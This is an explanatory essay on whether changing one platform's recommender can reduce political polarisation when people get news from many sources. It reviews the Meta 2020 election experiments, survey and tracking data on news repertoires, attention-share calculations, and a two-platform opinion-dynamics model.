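# Can changing one platform reduce political polarisation when people get news from several sources?

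## What is being asked, and why did it arise?

A recommender is the algorithm that chooses and orders what an online platform shows each user. Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and YouTube all use one, and much of the public gets political news from their feeds. Critics have long suspected recommenders of driving people with different politics further apart, and lawmakers have considered regulating them.

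People rarely depend on a single feed, though. They also watch television, read news sites, search the web, talk to friends and, lately, ask AI chatbots. A person's news repertoire is the set of sources they get news from and the share of their attention that each receives. A company that changes its recommender alters only one part of that repertoire. Researchers disagree about whether such a change can reduce political polarisation, and about why the best-known attempts had so little effect.

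### What a recommender does and how to change it

Unlike a search engine, a recommender picks items without a query from the user. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that it also usually tailors them more closely to the user. They distinguish recommenders from content moderation, in which a company removes posts that break its rules. In outline, the recommender gathers the remaining posts that a user could see, estimates how likely the user is to click on, like, share or keep watching each one, and puts the posts with the highest estimates at the top. The industry calls these reactions engagement.

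There are two common reasons for thinking that ranking posts by engagement polarises people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, describe a possible loop in which users respond to posts that match their politics, the software treats the response as a sign of success, and more posts of the same kind follow. The other reason is that hostility may attract engagement. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite a field experiment in which toxic posts did so. But among Piccardi and colleagues' own participants on X, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, although political posts drew more than other posts.

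A single-platform intervention is a change to one platform's recommender or content rules that leaves all other sources unchanged. The bluntest kind replaces the ranked feed with a chronological one, which shows posts from the accounts users follow, newest first. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tried this on Facebook and Instagram in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*.

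Other interventions keep the platform's ranking but move some posts lower in it. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) moved down all posts from friends, Pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning. They included non-political posts because these can also carry cues about identity. Piccardi and colleagues chose posts by content instead of source. Their browser extension sent participants' X feeds to a language model, which checked each political post for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The system moved down any post that expressed at least four of them.

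A platform can also add material, such as bridging content, which people on both sides of a divide find worthwhile. In one arm of their experiment, Stray and colleagues replaced political posts with others that a language model predicted both an average Republican and an average Democrat would find valuable, interesting and engaging. In another, they inserted news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed. They changed Facebook, Reddit and X together, but any one company could make the same change alone. The most drastic option is to remove the platform, as researchers do when they pay people to deactivate their accounts.

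### What polarisation means and how researchers measure it

Affective polarisation is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Issue polarisation is the distance between the policy opinions of opposing political groups. One can exist without much of the other. The University of Arizona's *Party Attitudes* gives the example of two people who hold nearly identical positions on taxes or immigration but still regard each other as a threat. Removing insults from a feed might reduce people's dislike of the other party without changing their views on taxes.

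Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with the feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Good Authority's *Americans’ views of the opposite party have declined even further* (2025) reproduces the instructions from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. Ratings above 50 mean a favourable feeling, ratings below 50 an unfavourable one, and 50 neither. Someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a thermometer gap of 45. Researchers average the gaps of everyone in the survey.

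A gap in degrees is hard to compare with results on other scales, so researchers often divide by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individuals scatter around the average. The result is an SD effect: an effect expressed as a fraction of the normal spread of an outcome among people. Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, in *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, provide the numbers for the United States. The average gap was 27.4 degrees in 1978 and 56.3 in 2020, and the standard deviation in 1978 was 26.7. The rise is therefore

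(56.3 − 27.4) / 26.7 = 28.9 / 26.7 ≈ 1.08 SD.

Changing a feed has far smaller effects than this. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, the thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees, or roughly 0.06 SD on the 1978 yardstick. Their main result is 0.027 SD because it refers to an index that combines the thermometers with a question about being friends with supporters of the other party, and that index has its own standard deviation. Piccardi and colleagues report a 2.11-degree rise in warmth towards the other party. Unlike the 1.5-degree figure, this doesn't account for any change in feelings about one's own party.

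Good Authority also warns against treating thermometer ratings as a measure of hatred, since the question asks only about favourable or cool feelings, and respondents who rate "the Democratic Party" may be thinking of its leaders rather than their neighbours. In the 1980s, the American survey switched from asking about "Democrats" and "Republicans" to asking about the parties. People who fill in the form themselves also rate the other party about 6 to 8 degrees lower than people who talk to an interviewer. Some of the long-run rise in measured polarisation may reflect such changes in method. An experiment largely avoids this problem because treated and untreated participants answer the same question in the same way at about the same time.

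### How the dispute began

Before 2023, a popular remedy proposed for polarisation was to show people less from sources that agree with them. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, calls it an "often-proposed solution" to echo chambers. Researchers needed a company's help to test it on a real platform, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, provided that help in 2020. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, describes the partnership between Meta's researchers and outside academics led by Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker. They altered the feeds of consenting users around that year's US presidential election, and *Science* and *Nature* published the first four papers in July 2023. The altered feeds produced no detectable change in polarisation.

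Many people took this to mean that Facebook was not to blame for polarisation. Axios ran the headline *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023), and Tech Policy Press, an online magazine, later collected similar ones, including "So maybe Facebook didn't ruin politics" from *The Atlantic*. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote that research was turning up little evidence that "key features of Meta’s platforms alone cause harmful ‘affective’ polarization". He added that the papers would not settle every debate, but Just Security, a law and policy site, objected that he had still gone much further than the researchers. Nyhan himself told *Science* that certain proposed remedies might be less promising than some people had hoped.

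An experiment that alters a feed for three months tests only that alteration, which might not reduce polarisation even if the feed contributes to it. Nyhan and colleagues list some possible reasons. Persuasion is difficult, especially in a heated campaign. Cutting like-minded content might reduce polarisation less than adding it would increase it. Social media is also a small part of what most people read and hear, so a large change on Facebook may be a small change in their overall news and information.

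Somazzi, Ferro and colleagues (2023), in *Social media battle for attention*, built their reply on the last of these. They argued that people mostly come across politics on Facebook by accident, so polarisation "might originate from (little) time spent on other news sources". They supported this with a mathematical model in which users divide their time between platforms. Nyhan and colleagues had already suggested this explanation, but the reply added a mechanism and a warning that policies aimed at a single platform may have limited impact. If the argument is right, changing one recommender may achieve little even if recommenders do polarise people.

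### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, was a lead author on two of the 2023 papers. Savchuk (2023), in *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook’s Role in Driving Polarization*, reports his thoughts on why the altered feeds made no difference. They include three separate claims: people get plenty of content outside social media, they "do other stuff with their time" when a feed becomes less engaging, and the role of social media in polarisation is "potentially overstated". If any of these is true, an experiment on one platform should produce a weak result, so a weak result cannot show which of them are true.

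Dilution is the shrinking of an intervention's effect because the changed platform supplies only part of a person's political information. Nobody has to change a habit for this to happen. Suppose that a platform supplies a fifth of what someone sees and hears about politics, that hostile material is equally common in all their sources, and that the company cuts it by half. The person's total exposure to hostility falls by a tenth. If attitudes respond in proportion, the effect is a fifth of what the same cut would achieve everywhere. (Somazzi and colleagues have something less proportional in mind, in which a little time in the wrong place can sustain a great deal of polarisation.)

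If people's other news sources dilute the effect of changing one platform, the effect should be larger among people who rely on that platform for politics, and larger again when researchers change several platforms at once. Nyhan and colleagues roughly tested the first prediction by comparing participants by, among other things, how much political content they had seen on Facebook before the experiment. None of their 272 subgroup estimates for the main outcomes was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence against dilution, because the amount of politics in someone's Facebook feed is a poor guide to how much of their political information comes from Facebook.

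Displacement is the movement of users, time or content from the changed platform to other sources. It requires people to change their behaviour, and whether they do seems to depend on the intervention. According to Savchuk, users with a chronological feed spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram and more on sites such as TikTok, YouTube and Reddit. But when Nyhan and colleagues ranked like-minded posts lower, time on Facebook hardly changed, and participants' self-reports were precise enough to rule out a change of 0.07 SD in their use of like-minded media elsewhere. Displacement could therefore help explain the weak result of the chronological feed, but it is a poor explanation for the result of ranking like-minded posts lower.

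To show that people cancel out an intervention by moving elsewhere, researchers need to know what those people saw there as well as how long they stayed. If someone spends an hour watching cooking videos instead of using Facebook, that hour does not restore any of the hostility the intervention reduced. It is harder to observe whether content also moves, because politicians and publishers have no reason to post elsewhere when only a few thousand users out of many millions see a different feed.

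The claim that platforms are a minor cause of polarisation concerns its origins, so the relevant evidence is mostly historical. Evidence that polarisation rose just as fast among people, and in countries, with little social media would support the claim. Boxell and colleagues compared twelve developed democracies over about four decades. Affective polarisation rose most in the United States, rose less in five other countries and fell in six. Rising polarisation had a weak or negative association with growth in the share of people who get news online, but a positive association with growth in the number of private 24-hour news channels and in polarisation among politicians. These findings support the claim, although twelve countries are not many and it is easy to read too much into correlations between trends. The pattern also differs from 2000 onwards, when polarisation trended upwards in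 every country except Britain and Germany.

A large fall in polarisation after people leave social media altogether would be evidence on the other side. The absence of a fall would be harder to interpret, because what reduces polarisation may differ from what caused it. Balanced news in a feed might reduce a dislike that television created. A feed might also create a dislike that remains after the feed changes, and Malhotra concedes that social media may have produced polarisation in the past. Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* gives some support for such a lasting effect. It describes a 2023 experiment on X by Ekaterina Zhuravskaya and colleagues, in which the algorithmic feed's effects on political views persisted after users went back to a chronological feed.

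## How many sources do people use, and how much does one platform supply?

The smaller a platform's share of a person's political information, the more other sources dilute the effect of changing that platform. Nobody has good data on this share, because most surveys record whether people use a source but not how much they take from it, and a platform's logs cover only what happens on that platform. Any estimate has to combine several kinds of evidence.

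### What people say they use

Pew Research Center's *News Platform Fact Sheet* (2026) has the fullest recent figures for the United States, from an August survey of 5,166 adults. In that survey, 70% said they got news from search engines at least sometimes, 66% from news websites or apps, 63% from television and 59% from social media. Fewer got news from radio (44%), email newsletters (34%), podcasts (32%), print (22%) and AI chatbots (15%). These percentages add up to 405, so the average adult uses about four of the nine channels at least sometimes. The percentages who use each channel often add up to only 148, so the average adult uses about one and a half channels often.

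No social platform is a regular news source for most US adults. In Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026), 40% of adults say they regularly get news on Facebook, 34% on YouTube, 23% on Instagram, 20% on TikTok and 10% on X. A new recommender on X would therefore directly alter the regular news of about one adult in ten. These shares also vary with age. *1 in 5 Americans Regularly Get News on TikTok* (Matsa, 2026) reports that 39% of adults under 30 regularly get news on TikTok, up from 9% in 2020.

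The pattern is similar elsewhere. The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers about 2,000 people in each of 48 countries and territories. On average, 54% got news from social media and video networks, 52% from television and 51% from news organisations' own websites and apps. Only 12% got news from social media and video networks alone, so more than three-quarters of the people who get news there also get it somewhere else. But the 12% has doubled since 2020, and the institute believes many in this group are withdrawing from news and see it only occasionally, while online for other reasons.

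Counts of individual news sources are higher than counts of channels, and they depend heavily on what the survey asks. In 2024 Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, found that adults used an average of 6.9 news sources. By 2026 the average was around 12, and 18 among people aged 25 to 34, according to Telecompaper's *One fifth of UK adults use AI tools to access news*. Much of that increase may come from new wording. Ofcom's *News Report 2026* (2026) explains that reported use rose on every platform because the survey now defines news more broadly, to include what people come across by chance, and asks about the past month instead of "nowadays".

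### AI chatbots as a news source

Estimates for chatbots vary even more. The Reuters Institute found that 4% of people in the UK use them for news, the lowest figure in its survey. Ofcom's *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026) gives a share about five times as high. Both could be right, because the Reuters Institute counts people who use a standalone chatbot for news in a given week, while Ofcom asks about AI tools over a month and uses its broader definition of news.

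US surveys differ on whether more people are getting news from chatbots. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in January and found no increase over the previous year. Pew Research Center found a rise from 9% in 2025 to 15% in August 2026. Verasight's *AI chatbots are rarely used as a daily news source* (2026), a July poll of 1,690 US adults, found that 19% get news from chatbots at least sometimes. But it also found that 75% get news from social media, compared with 59% in Pew's survey, so its respondents may report more online news use in general.

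Chatbots are a minor source on all these measures. Only 3% of Pew's respondents often get news from one, and 1% prefer chatbots to every other channel. Van Green (2026) reports in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* that 8% of US adults had used one to get information about the election.

According to the Reuters Institute, people who get news from chatbots also tend to use an unusually wide range of other outlets and platforms. It classes 38% of them as "news lovers", its most engaged group, compared with 22% of all respondents. For now, chatbots seem mostly to add another source for people who already used many. This could change if less engaged people start using them, particularly because only 42% of those who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source. The others presumably get much of their news from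 the chatbot's own wording.

### Survey answers and tracked behaviour

People often report their own news habits inaccurately. Markus Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared Americans' survey answers about watching network television news with audience measurements by Nielsen, a ratings company. On average, the survey answers put viewing at three times the level Nielsen measured.

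People can also under-report the news they see on social media. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and TikTok told the Reuters Institute that they generally see news there only when they are online for other reasons. Someone who scrolls past political posts while looking for family photos may forget them or not think of them as news.

Automatic tracking doesn't rely on people's memory, and it gives television a much larger role. *Evaluating the fake news problem at the scale of the information ecosystem* (Allen, Howland and colleagues, 2020) combined records of television, desktop and mobile use in the United States. News made up at most 14.2% of Americans' daily media consumption, and television supplied roughly five times as much of it as online sources did. Digital devices rank higher in Pew's survey, where they reach 88% of adults and television reaches 63%, but Pew counts people and Allen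 and colleagues counted time. Someone who leaves a news channel on all evening and glances at two headlines on a phone would count once for each medium in Pew's survey.

The tracking data are from the late 2010s, and television has since become a less common source of news. The share of US adults who often get news from it fell from 40% in 2020 to 31% in 2026, according to Pew. Tracking is also incomplete, because software that logs a visit to Facebook usually can't record which posts appeared, and a television meter can't measure whether anyone was paying attention. Ofcom says it is exploring automatic monitoring for its own survey.

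### Inside one feed: Facebook in 2020

Meta's partnership with outside academics filled one of these gaps by using Meta's logs of what people saw in their feeds. In the same paper as their experiment, Nyhan and colleagues described the feeds of all US adults who used Facebook at least monthly, over about three months before the 2020 presidential election. Civic content, meaning content about politics, made up 6.9% of what the median user saw, and news made up 6.7%. A news story about politics might count as both, so adding the two figures could count it twice.

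Facebook could have supplied a small or large share of the politics people encountered, depending on what else they saw and heard. Someone who scrolled past 300 posts a day would have seen about 20 political ones. Those posts were a small addition if the person also watched an hour of television news every evening, but they might have been most of the politics the person encountered if they followed no other news.

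The figures are also six years old, and Facebook has changed since then. Meta said in 2025 that it would put more news on Facebook, and the Reuters Institute thinks this probably affected how many people report getting news there. In Pew's surveys, the share of US adults who regularly get news on Facebook fell from 36% in 2020 to 30% in 2023 and then rose to 40% in 2026.

### Several sources need not mean several views

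Elizabeth Dubois and Grant Blank argued in *The echo chamber is overstated* (2018) that research on a single medium exaggerates how isolated people are. Someone with a one-sided Twitter feed may still watch the BBC and argue with colleagues, and a study of Twitter would miss both. They surveyed 2,000 adult internet users in the UK and found that people who were interested in politics or used varied media tended to avoid echo chambers. They concluded that only a small part of the population was likely to be in one. Their evidence is self-reported, so it has the same weaknesses as other surveys.

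Studying television as well as the web can reveal more political segregation than studying the web alone. In *Quantifying partisan news diets in Web and TV audiences*, Muise, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2022) analysed billions of records of Americans' browsing and viewing between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that about 4% of Americans were politically segregated in their online news, compared with 17% through television. Television viewers were also several times more likely than online news readers to keep to a partisan diet from one month to the next.

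Adding sources makes a person's news less one-sided only if the new sources differ in outlook from the old ones. A conservative who watches Fox News, listens to talk radio and follows conservative Pages on Facebook has three sources with much the same outlook. Several channels can also carry news from the same organisation. Someone who watches the BBC at night, reads its website at work and sees its clips on Instagram would count as using three channels in a survey like Pew's, but all of that news comes from the BBC. The Reuters Institute points out that people on social media often see news from established providers.

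Even on one platform, people differ in how much of their content comes from like-minded sources. Using Facebook's logs, Nyhan and colleagues found that the median user got 50.4% of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter. Political posts were somewhat more one-sided, with 29% of users getting more than three-quarters of theirs from like-minded sources.

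People who mix sources are often those who follow the news most. In Reuters Institute surveys, people who get news from online creators use more traditional media than the average person, and only 3% of all respondents rely on creators alone. The least engaged group, who typically see news about once a week and have little interest in it, grew from 16% of respondents in 2021 to 25% in 2026.

None of these datasets follows the same people across their feeds, television and conversations, so we cannot tell how often people with a one-sided Facebook feed also watch one-sided television, or how often television balances the feed. Sources that lean the same way as the feed will keep supplying the same material after the platform changes it, while sources that balance the feed may already have been limiting its influence.

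### Measuring a platform's share of attention

A platform's reach is the proportion of people who use it. Reach is easy to measure, but it doesn't measure how much news people get from the platform. In its 2025 survey, Ofcom found that the BBC reached 67% of UK adults with news and Meta reached 39%. Someone who sees one headline a week on Facebook counts as much towards Meta's 39% as someone who sees dozens every day.

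The economist Andrea Prat proposed a better measure in *Media Power* (2018). A source's attention share for one person is the time that person gives to the source, divided by the time they give to all their news sources. Its attention share for a population is the average of these individual shares:

attention share = (1/N) × Σ (tᵢ / Tᵢ)

Here N is the number of people, tᵢ is the time person i spends on the source and Tᵢ is that person's total news time. Everyone counts equally, as in an election, whether they follow the news for two hours a day or ten minutes.

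Three hypothetical people use the same platform. Ann follows the news closely through television, a newspaper's website, the radio and the platform. Ben gets news from television, a news site and the platform. Cara has little interest in news and gets nearly all of it from the platform, with the rest coming from a friend's occasional remarks.

| | Platform (minutes a day) | Television | Everything else | Total | Platform's share |
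| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | 5 | 50 | 45 | 100 | 5% |
| Ben | 4 | 20 | 16 | 40 | 10% |
| Cara | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 90% |

The platform reaches all three people, so its reach is 100%. It takes up 18 of their 150 minutes, or 12%. Its attention share is (5% + 10% + 90%) / 3 = 35%. Television takes up 47% of the minutes, but its attention share is (50% + 50% + 0%) / 3, or about 33%, slightly below the platform's. The ranking changes because attention share weights each person equally, so Ann's longer news time counts no more than Cara's ten minutes.

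Surveys that count sources without recording the time spent on each would show these differences less clearly. An analyst who knew only that Ann had four sources, Ben three and Cara two might assume that each person divided their attention equally, which would put the platform's share at 25%, 33% and 50%. The average, 36%, is almost exactly right in this example, but the analyst would greatly underestimate how much Cara differs from Ann and Ben.

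Other sources dilute a change to the platform less for people who get most of their news there. Suppose again that the platform halves its hostile material, which started out equally common in all their sources. Ann's total exposure to hostility falls by 2.5%, Ben's by 5% and Cara's by 45%. The average fall is 17.5%, but Cara accounts for about six-sevenths of it. An experiment that recruited mainly people like Ann and Ben would probably detect no effect, even though the change nearly halved Cara's exposure.

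We can be less sure that it would also change Cara's opinions. Prat designed the measure to set an upper limit on how far a media owner could sway voters. An owner with a large share of someone's attention has the opportunity to influence them but may not succeed. Cara also sees only nine minutes of news a day on the platform. If attitudes depend on the amount of hostile material people see rather than its proportion, the difference in effect between Cara and Ann would be far smaller than their attention shares suggest, because halving that material would remove less than twice as much from Cara's day as from Ann's.

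## What does a model of two competing platforms predict?

The calculations about Ann, Ben and Cara treated each person separately. But people influence one another, so a change to Cara's feed could affect Ann through what Cara posts or says. The model that Somazzi and colleagues used to question single-platform policies includes this influence. It has one neutral platform and one that connects like-minded people. In the model, polarisation can persist even when everyone spends most of their time on the neutral platform.

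The equations support the claim about persistence better than the claim about policy. Polarisation can survive when people spend most of their time on a neutral platform, though at a much lower level. In the simplest version of the model, changing only the polarising platform can eliminate polarisation.

### How opinions change in the model

The model extends an earlier one with a single platform, which Baumann, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling echo chambers and polarization dynamics in social networks*, designed to explain how moderate people become extreme. Each person i has an opinion xᵢ on one two-sided issue, such as abortion. The sign of xᵢ is the side the person takes, and its size is how strongly they take it. Zero is neutral, and there is no upper limit. With two platforms, opinions follow this equation:

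dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + K₁ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ⁽¹⁾ tanh(cxⱼ) + K₂ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ⁽²⁾ tanh(cxⱼ)

The left-hand side is the rate at which person i's opinion changes. On the right, −xᵢ pulls the opinion back towards zero, so someone who hears from nobody gradually becomes neutral. The first sum adds up the influence of everyone who reaches person i on platform 1, and the second does the same for platform 2. Aᵢⱼ is 1 if person j is reaching person i on that platform at that moment, and 0 if not.

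K measures how strongly each contact on a platform moves opinions. Somazzi and colleagues call it the platform's social influence or political focus. It would be low for a site for holiday photographs and high for a site full of political argument.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1, so people push others towards their own side, and push harder the stronger their opinion, up to a limit. The number c represents how controversial the topic is, and sets how quickly influence approaches that limit as opinions get stronger. In the simulations, c = 3, so someone with an opinion of 0.1 exerts 29% of the maximum influence, and someone with an opinion of 1 exerts more than 99%.

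Each person divides their time between the platforms, and ρ is the share they spend on a given one. Most people seldom post, but a few post a great deal. An active user reaches a fixed number of the people on the same platform at that moment, and half of these contacts influence the active user in return.

The recommender decides who those people are. The chance that it connects person i to person j is proportional to

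|xᵢ − xⱼ|^(−β)

where β is the recommender's homophily, its tendency to connect those who think alike. Suppose that Dana has an opinion of 1, Eve 0.5 and Frank −1. Frank's opinion is four times as far from Dana's as Eve's is. If β = 0, the recommender ignores opinions and is equally likely to connect Dana to either of them. If β = 1, it is four times as likely to choose Eve, and if β = 3, it is 64 times as likely.

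In the model, two people on the same side make each other more extreme, and two people on opposite sides pull each other towards the middle. Somazzi and colleagues considered adding people who move away from opposing views, but left them out because they did not expect this to change the results qualitatively. That expectation may be wrong. In *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model*, Araújo (2026) added such reactions to a different model and found that a neutral platform then polarised people the most.

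### Consensus, one-sided radicalisation and polarisation

Baumann and colleagues simulated 1,000 people on a single platform, with starting opinions spread evenly between −1 and 1. They found three kinds of outcome, all of which can occur with K = 3.

When the topic was uncontroversial (c = 0.05), every opinion shrank to zero, so the model reached consensus. People with mild opinions influenced each other too weakly to overcome the pull back to neutral, even though the recommender favoured like-minded contacts.

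When the topic was controversial (c = 3) and contacts were random (β = 0), everyone ended up with a strong opinion on the same side, which is called one-sided radicalisation. This can happen even when opinions start evenly split, because a small majority forms by chance and draws in everyone else, and its members then reinforce one another's opinions.

Polarisation needed both a controversial topic (c = 3) and homophily (β = 3). People then heard mostly from their own side, and the population split into two camps that grew more extreme and had little contact. For moderate values of β, one camp eventually absorbs the other, but the time this takes grows at least exponentially with β, so a strongly divided population can stay divided for too long to simulate.

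*Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of this kind of model, says that echo chambers and polarisation appear together in these models because reinforcement and homophily produce both. A recommender that broke up the echo chambers would leave the reinforcement in place.

In the two-platform version, Somazzi and colleagues gave one platform a low political focus and a neutral recommender (β = 0), and the other a higher political focus and a homophilic recommender. They varied how people divided their time between the two. At some settings, polarisation persists even when people spend most of their time on the neutral platform. The range of these settings shrinks when the other platform's recommender is less homophilic.

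### How much polarisation survives?

A simplified version of the equation gives the size of the polarisation that persists. This calculation is not in the paper. It assumes that the neutral platform has no political influence (K = 0) and that the other platform (the "political platform" from here on) connects people only with others on their own side. It also assumes that the average person hears from one other person at a time while on the political platform (a contact factor of 1).

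People hear from others on the political platform only while they are using it, so its influence on them is proportional to the time they spend there. Let ρ be the share of time on the neutral platform, which leaves 1 − ρ for the political one. Once opinions have stopped changing, each camp's opinion x satisfies

x = K(1 − ρ) tanh(cx)

Neutrality (x = 0) is always a solution, but two opposing camps are possible only if Kc(1 − ρ) is greater than 1. A small opinion x produces an influence of about Kc(1 − ρ) times x, and the opinion grows only if that influence is stronger than the pull back to neutral, which requires the multiple to be above 1. With K = c = 3, polarisation therefore requires people to spend more than about 11% of their time on the political platform.

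| Time on the neutral platform | Total influence, K(1 − ρ) | Strength of opinion in each camp | Strength divided by total influence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| 85% | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Somazzi and colleagues found that polarisation survives when people spend 80% of their time on the neutral platform. But the camps are then 1.12 apart instead of 6, which is slightly less than a fifth of the polarisation for a fifth of the time on the political platform. Polarisation falls roughly in proportion to time on the political platform, but faster near the cut-off.

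Some measures of polarisation would not show this fall clearly. A map of which outcome occurs would put 0% and 80% in the same region, because there are two camps in both cases. Dividing opinions by total influence would also hide most of the fall, since the result drops only from 1.00 to 0.93 (last column of the table). These measures might be reasonable for someone who cares only about which side people take, for instance in a yes-or-no vote, but would mislead someone who cares about how far apart the two sides are.

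The exact figures depend on the contact factor, which Baumann and colleagues derive as m(1 + r)⟨a⟩, where m is the number of people an active user reaches, r is the chance of influence in return and ⟨a⟩ is average activity. Their settings (m = 10, r = 0.5 and an average activity of about 0.041) give a factor of 0.61. People would then have to spend about 18% of their time on the political platform for polarisation to occur, instead of 11%. At 20% there would still be two camps, but with opinions of only 0.19, about nine-tenths lower than the 1.84 reached if people spent all their time there.

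### Less politics or less sorting

A company can change a platform in two ways, which work very differently in the model. It can show people less politics, which lowers K, or sort people less by their politics, which lowers β.

Lowering K weakens everyone's opinions. If people spend all their time on the political platform, cutting K from 3 to 1.5 also reduces the strength of opinion in each camp from 3 to 1.5. If they spend only a fifth of their time there, time on the neutral platform has already brought the population near the cut-off for polarisation. Halving K then ends polarisation, because it lowers Kc(1 − ρ) from 1.8 to 0.9, below the cut-off. Other sources therefore leave less polarisation for an intervention to remove, but they can increase the proportion that it removes.

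Lowering β gives people more contact with the other side, and in the equation each of these contacts cancels one from their own side. If a quarter of contacts cross the divide, the net influence is 75% minus 25%, or half of what it would be if none did. As long as two balanced camps remain, the strength of their opinions also halves, from 3 to 1.5.

If one camp wins, every contact is with someone on the same side, whatever the value of β, and opinions return to full strength. In simulations by Baumann and colleagues, random contact on a controversial topic ended in one-sided radicalisation, which removed issue polarisation but left people with extreme opinions.

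This prediction is hard to take literally, since a neutral feed is very unlikely to lead all Americans to take the same side on abortion. The model leaves out parties, churches and families, which help keep people's views stable, so it probably overestimates how easily one side wins over the other.

A neutral platform that carries some politics can have the same effect. If the two camps are equal in size, random contacts with them cancel out, so the table above would still hold. But if one camp is larger, random contacts favour it. Suppose people spend 80% of their time on a neutral platform with K = 0.5 and the rest on the political platform with K = 3. By the same simplified equation, the smaller camp collapses once the larger one holds more than about 61% of the population.

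It is also unclear how far a company could lower β. Baumann and colleagues use it for everything that brings similar people together, including both algorithms and people's own choices. Somazzi and colleagues attribute it entirely to the recommender, and let users choose a platform but not their contacts there. To justify this, they cite evidence that new links on Facebook increased abruptly after the site began suggesting people to connect with. But a user who has followed only conservatives for ten years would still see mostly conservatives in a chronological feed.

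Researchers have tested changes of both kinds, as well as some that don't fit the model. Nyhan and colleagues mainly lowered β when they moved like-minded posts down the feed. Piccardi and colleagues moved down hostile political posts, which has no exact equivalent in the model because its opinions have a side and a strength but no tone.

### What happens when users choose their platforms

In the results so far, everyone divides their time in the same fixed way. Somazzi and colleagues also let users choose how to divide their time between two platforms with equal K and different β. They assumed that people want mostly agreement and some variety. In the main simulations, each user was most satisfied when 20% of their recent contacts had opinions beyond a set distance from their own, and satisfaction fell with the square of any departure from that target. Users reconsidered how to divide their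 time every 100 steps, so their platform use changed much faster than their opinions.

All users had the same target, but they still separated. With β = 2 on one platform and β = 1 on the other, the most active tenth of users spent nearly all their time on the more homophilic platform, while the other 90% spent only about 30% of theirs there. Active users tend to become more extreme because the people they reach influence them in return.

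People with the same target can divide their time between platforms differently. In an example with invented numbers, a moderate and an extremist both want 20% of their contacts to be distant in opinion. For the moderate, the share might be 5% on the more homophilic platform and 25% on the other. They would reach the target by spending a quarter of their time on the more homophilic platform and the rest on the other. The extremist is further from most people, so the shares might be 20% and 60%. They would reach the target by spending all their time on the more homophilic platform.

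Satisfaction was about 40% higher with two platforms than with one at the settings that Somazzi and colleagues highlight (β = 1 and β = 2), while the standard deviation of opinions hardly changed. They explain that segregation tends to increase polarisation, but this is offset because moderates hear less from extremists. They suggest that having several platforms might even help to curb polarisation without reducing engagement, although polarisation stayed about the same at the highlighted settings.

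The standard deviation could also stay the same even if moderates became more moderate while a small group of activists became more extreme, which many people would consider worse than no change. Detecting this would require the full distribution of opinions for each group.

The result does not hold at other settings. When both platforms had very homophilic recommenders (β = 5 on each), satisfaction dropped significantly and polarisation rose, which Somazzi and colleagues call the worst possible scenario. If either platform had β = 0, the population radicalised to one side. When the target was 10% distant contacts instead of 20%, high values of β on both platforms made users both more satisfied and more polarised.

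Nobody has measured real people's target, and Somazzi and colleagues call for surveys or experiments to estimate it. Even if people do want some disagreement, the outcome may not be good. In a separate model of platform choice (Banisch, Jacob and colleagues, 2026, *The social dilemma of online segregation*), users who preferred diversity could still end up in segregated echo chambers.

### Does the policy conclusion follow?

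Somazzi and colleagues compared populations that divide their time differently between the two platforms, but did not simulate a regulation. A population that has always spent 80% of its time on a neutral platform is not the same as one whose platform has just changed. Testing the policy conclusion therefore requires starting from a particular situation, changing one platform and working out the new result.

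Suppose, in the simplified equation, people spend 80% of their time on the neutral platform (K = 0) and 20% on the political platform (K = 3), with c = 3. The two camps start at +0.56 and −0.56.

| Change to one platform | Where opinions settle |
| --- | --- |
| The neutral platform gets a different recommender | +0.56 and −0.56, as before |
| The political platform shows half as much politics (K = 1.5) | 0 |
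| The political platform stops sorting people (β = 0) | Everyone at +0.56, or everyone at −0.56 |
| The neutral platform loses an eighth of its time to the political one | +0.89 and −0.89 |

These single-platform interventions range from useless to completely effective, and one of them makes polarisation worse. The model therefore implies that changing a platform has little effect if that platform was contributing little to polarisation, not that changing one platform has little effect in general.

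In the simplified equation, a platform's contribution to polarisation is the product of its K, the share of time people spend there, and the amount by which same-side contacts outnumber opposing ones. A platform that takes up most of people's time can therefore contribute less than one that takes up a fifth of it, if the first has little political content or mixes the two sides evenly.

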